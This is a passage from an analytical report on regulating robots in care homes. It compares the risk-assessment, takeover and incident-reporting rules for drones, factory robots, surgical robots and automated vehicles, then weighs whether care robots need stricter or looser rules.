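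The usual method for assessing drone operations bases the risk on the drone's size and speed, how many people are below and how busy the airspace is. At the lowest levels, the organisation can just declare that it meets many of the requirements. At higher levels it has to supply evidence, and an independent body has to check the evidence for the most demanding requirements. The same scale would work in care if it also took frailty into account. A declaration might be enough for a robot that carries linen in a locked corridor, while one that works near people with walking frames would need an outside check.

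The method also divides the space around a flight into three zones. The drone normally stays in an inner volume. If it strays into the band around that volume, it follows a set procedure to return or land. Beyond the band is a buffer on the ground in case the drone falls. A meal-carrying robot could have similar zones, so that it slows down and calls someone before it reaches a stairwell.

A European organisation that wants one person to fly several drones beyond their line of sight generally has to justify this in its risk assessment. Care homes could take the same approach to remote supervisors of robots. A home could ask for drills in which two or three robots request help at once, rather than accept a supplier's ratio of 11 robots to one employee.

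### The sectors compared

| Sector | Permitted use | Takeover | Who explains failures to whom | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factories** (ISO 10218:2025; US standard for users of mobile robots, September 2026) | One application, in a controlled space with trained adults | Automatic stop; no person needed to prevent a collision | Manufacturer to integrator, then to the factory and its workers | Risk assessment, measured stops, tested safety functions |
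| **Surgery** (FDA clearance) | Specific procedures | By a surgeon who is present throughout | Manufacturer to regulator and surgeon | Often equivalence to an older device; clinical data for 19 of 49 robots |
| **Roads** (UN Regulation 157 in force; Regulation 185 adopted June 2026) | Lane keeping on roads without pedestrians; for driverless vehicles, the conditions of their approval | Driver has at least 10 s, except after severe failures; a driverless vehicle must reach a safe state itself | Manufacturer to approval body and users | Audit, track and road tests; for driverless vehicles also a safety case and continued reporting |
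| **Drones** (US Part 107 in force, Part 108 pending; EU Regulation 2019/947) | Named conditions, often one aircraft type and route | Pilot within sight, or remote staff and automatic procedures beyond it | Organisation to aviation authority | Risk assessment, with stronger proof for riskier flights |
| **Care** (ISO 13482; EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027) | Manufacturer's intended use and the home's own limits | No general time limit or staffing ratio | Manufacturer to operator, largely through the manual | Manufacturer's assessment, sometimes an outside check; no fixed amount of operating evidence |

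### What care can borrow

Permission by stated conditions is the easiest of these practices to adopt. A care home could write a permission for the water robot, naming the software version, the resident, the route, the hours, the person responsible and an end date. Somebody would have to reassess the resident before the robot could continue past that date.

Automatic safe states matter in every sector except surgery, where the surgeon can take over at once. Automated cars and drones each have a procedure for reaching a safe state that starts even if no person responds. A care robot needs such a procedure for each stage of its task.

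Incident reporting would probably help care more than it has helped factories, because most care homes have only a few robots. Suppose a robot makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 20,000 trips. A home whose robot makes six trips a day would see the mistake about once in nine years, and staff would probably call it a freak accident. Across 500 such homes, the mistake would happen about once a week. If the homes report to the manufacturer or a regulator, someone can recognise the pattern within a month and warn the homes that haven't seen it yet.

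The reports should include near misses as well as injuries. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance on "reportable occurrences" for the new UN rules. Care robots would need their own list of events, such as a resident leaning on the robot, a second dose of medicine or an unanswered alert.

### What doesn't carry over

The other sectors mostly assume that people near the machine can get out of its way or that somebody can keep them out. A factory worker can step back behind a line and a pilot can change course, but a woman in an armchair may be unable to do anything when a robot comes too close. Warning sounds and flashing lights therefore protect her much less than they protect a worker, and the robot has to avoid her without her help.

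A required separation distance would rule out tasks such as lifting and washing, which involve touching the person. For these tasks, the robot needs to distinguish intended contact from contact that is going wrong, such as a hand trapped under a strap. Surgeons make this distinction by watching a small part of the body that they have prepared and fixed in place, but a carer has to watch a whole person, who may shift her weight at any moment.

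Homes also lack trained bystanders. A bystander may be a grandson who thinks the robot is a toy or a neighbour who has let herself in. Such people can't be expected to have read the manual, so the stop button has to be obvious to a stranger, and pressing it must not make the robot drop anyone it is holding.

### Should care be stricter than the rest?

People who want stricter rules for care can point to surgery. There, a specialist must be present throughout when a machine touches the body of a patient who can't move away, even if the robot has done the task thousands of times. A frail resident in a lifting robot is in the same position, often with a less qualified person beside her. It is hard to see why she should get less protection because the task is routine.

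A care home resident may be less able than a driver or a factory worker to report a machine that nearly hit her, and if she has dementia, she may not remember it by the evening. A care home can therefore have a poor robot for months without learning about it, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before using one. Care homes also lack much of the expertise that other sectors require. Surgeons and pilots have licences, but an agency carer may supervise a robot on her first night in the building.

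This supports keeping a carer at the bedside when a robot lifts people or feeds those who could choke, but not a stricter rule for everything a care robot does. A robot that plays an exercise video has little in common with one that mills bone, and if both required similar paperwork, small homes would stop using the robot for exercise videos first.

### Or is it already too strict?

The opposite argument starts from people who have no help at all. In road traffic, the benchmark is a careful human driver, which is sensible because somebody would otherwise be driving. But a woman who lives alone and wants a glass of water at night has no carer to compare the robot with. CSIS makes the related point that the rule requiring operators to keep drones in sight becomes a serious limitation after disasters, when people need help across dozens of miles.

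The choice of comparison also determines how long she has to wait for a robot. Suppose she falls once in 2,000 walks to the kitchen, and an attentive carer bringing her water would cause a fall once in 200,000 visits (both figures are invented). By the earlier rule of thumb, showing that a robot is safer than walking takes about 6,000 visits without a fall, which a thousand robots making one visit a night could complete in six nights. Showing that it is as safe as the carer takes about 600,000 visits without a fall, which would take the same robots more than a year and a half. In that time, a thousand women walking to the kitchen every night would have about 300 falls.

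That is a strong argument for using the lower benchmark in private homes, as long as the robot replaces the walk and the trials include people like her. The argument is weaker in a care home, which could lower the benchmark by leaving a shift unfilled. The robot there should be compared with the staff the home has committed to provide.

The law is also less strict about care robots than this argument suggests. Nobody has to approve each use of a meal carrier the way the FAA approves each use of a drone that flies out of its operator's sight. For someone at home alone, the obstacle to using a robot is often the manufacturer's manual, as with Tim and the Obi feeding arm.

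Drone rules avoid this problem by stating a general restriction together with a procedure for exceptions. A feeding robot's manual could do the same. It could add a list of permitted foods and a new assessment every six months to the swallowing assessment and call button suggested for Tim. The therapist who makes the assessment should not work for the organisation that would save a carer's wages.
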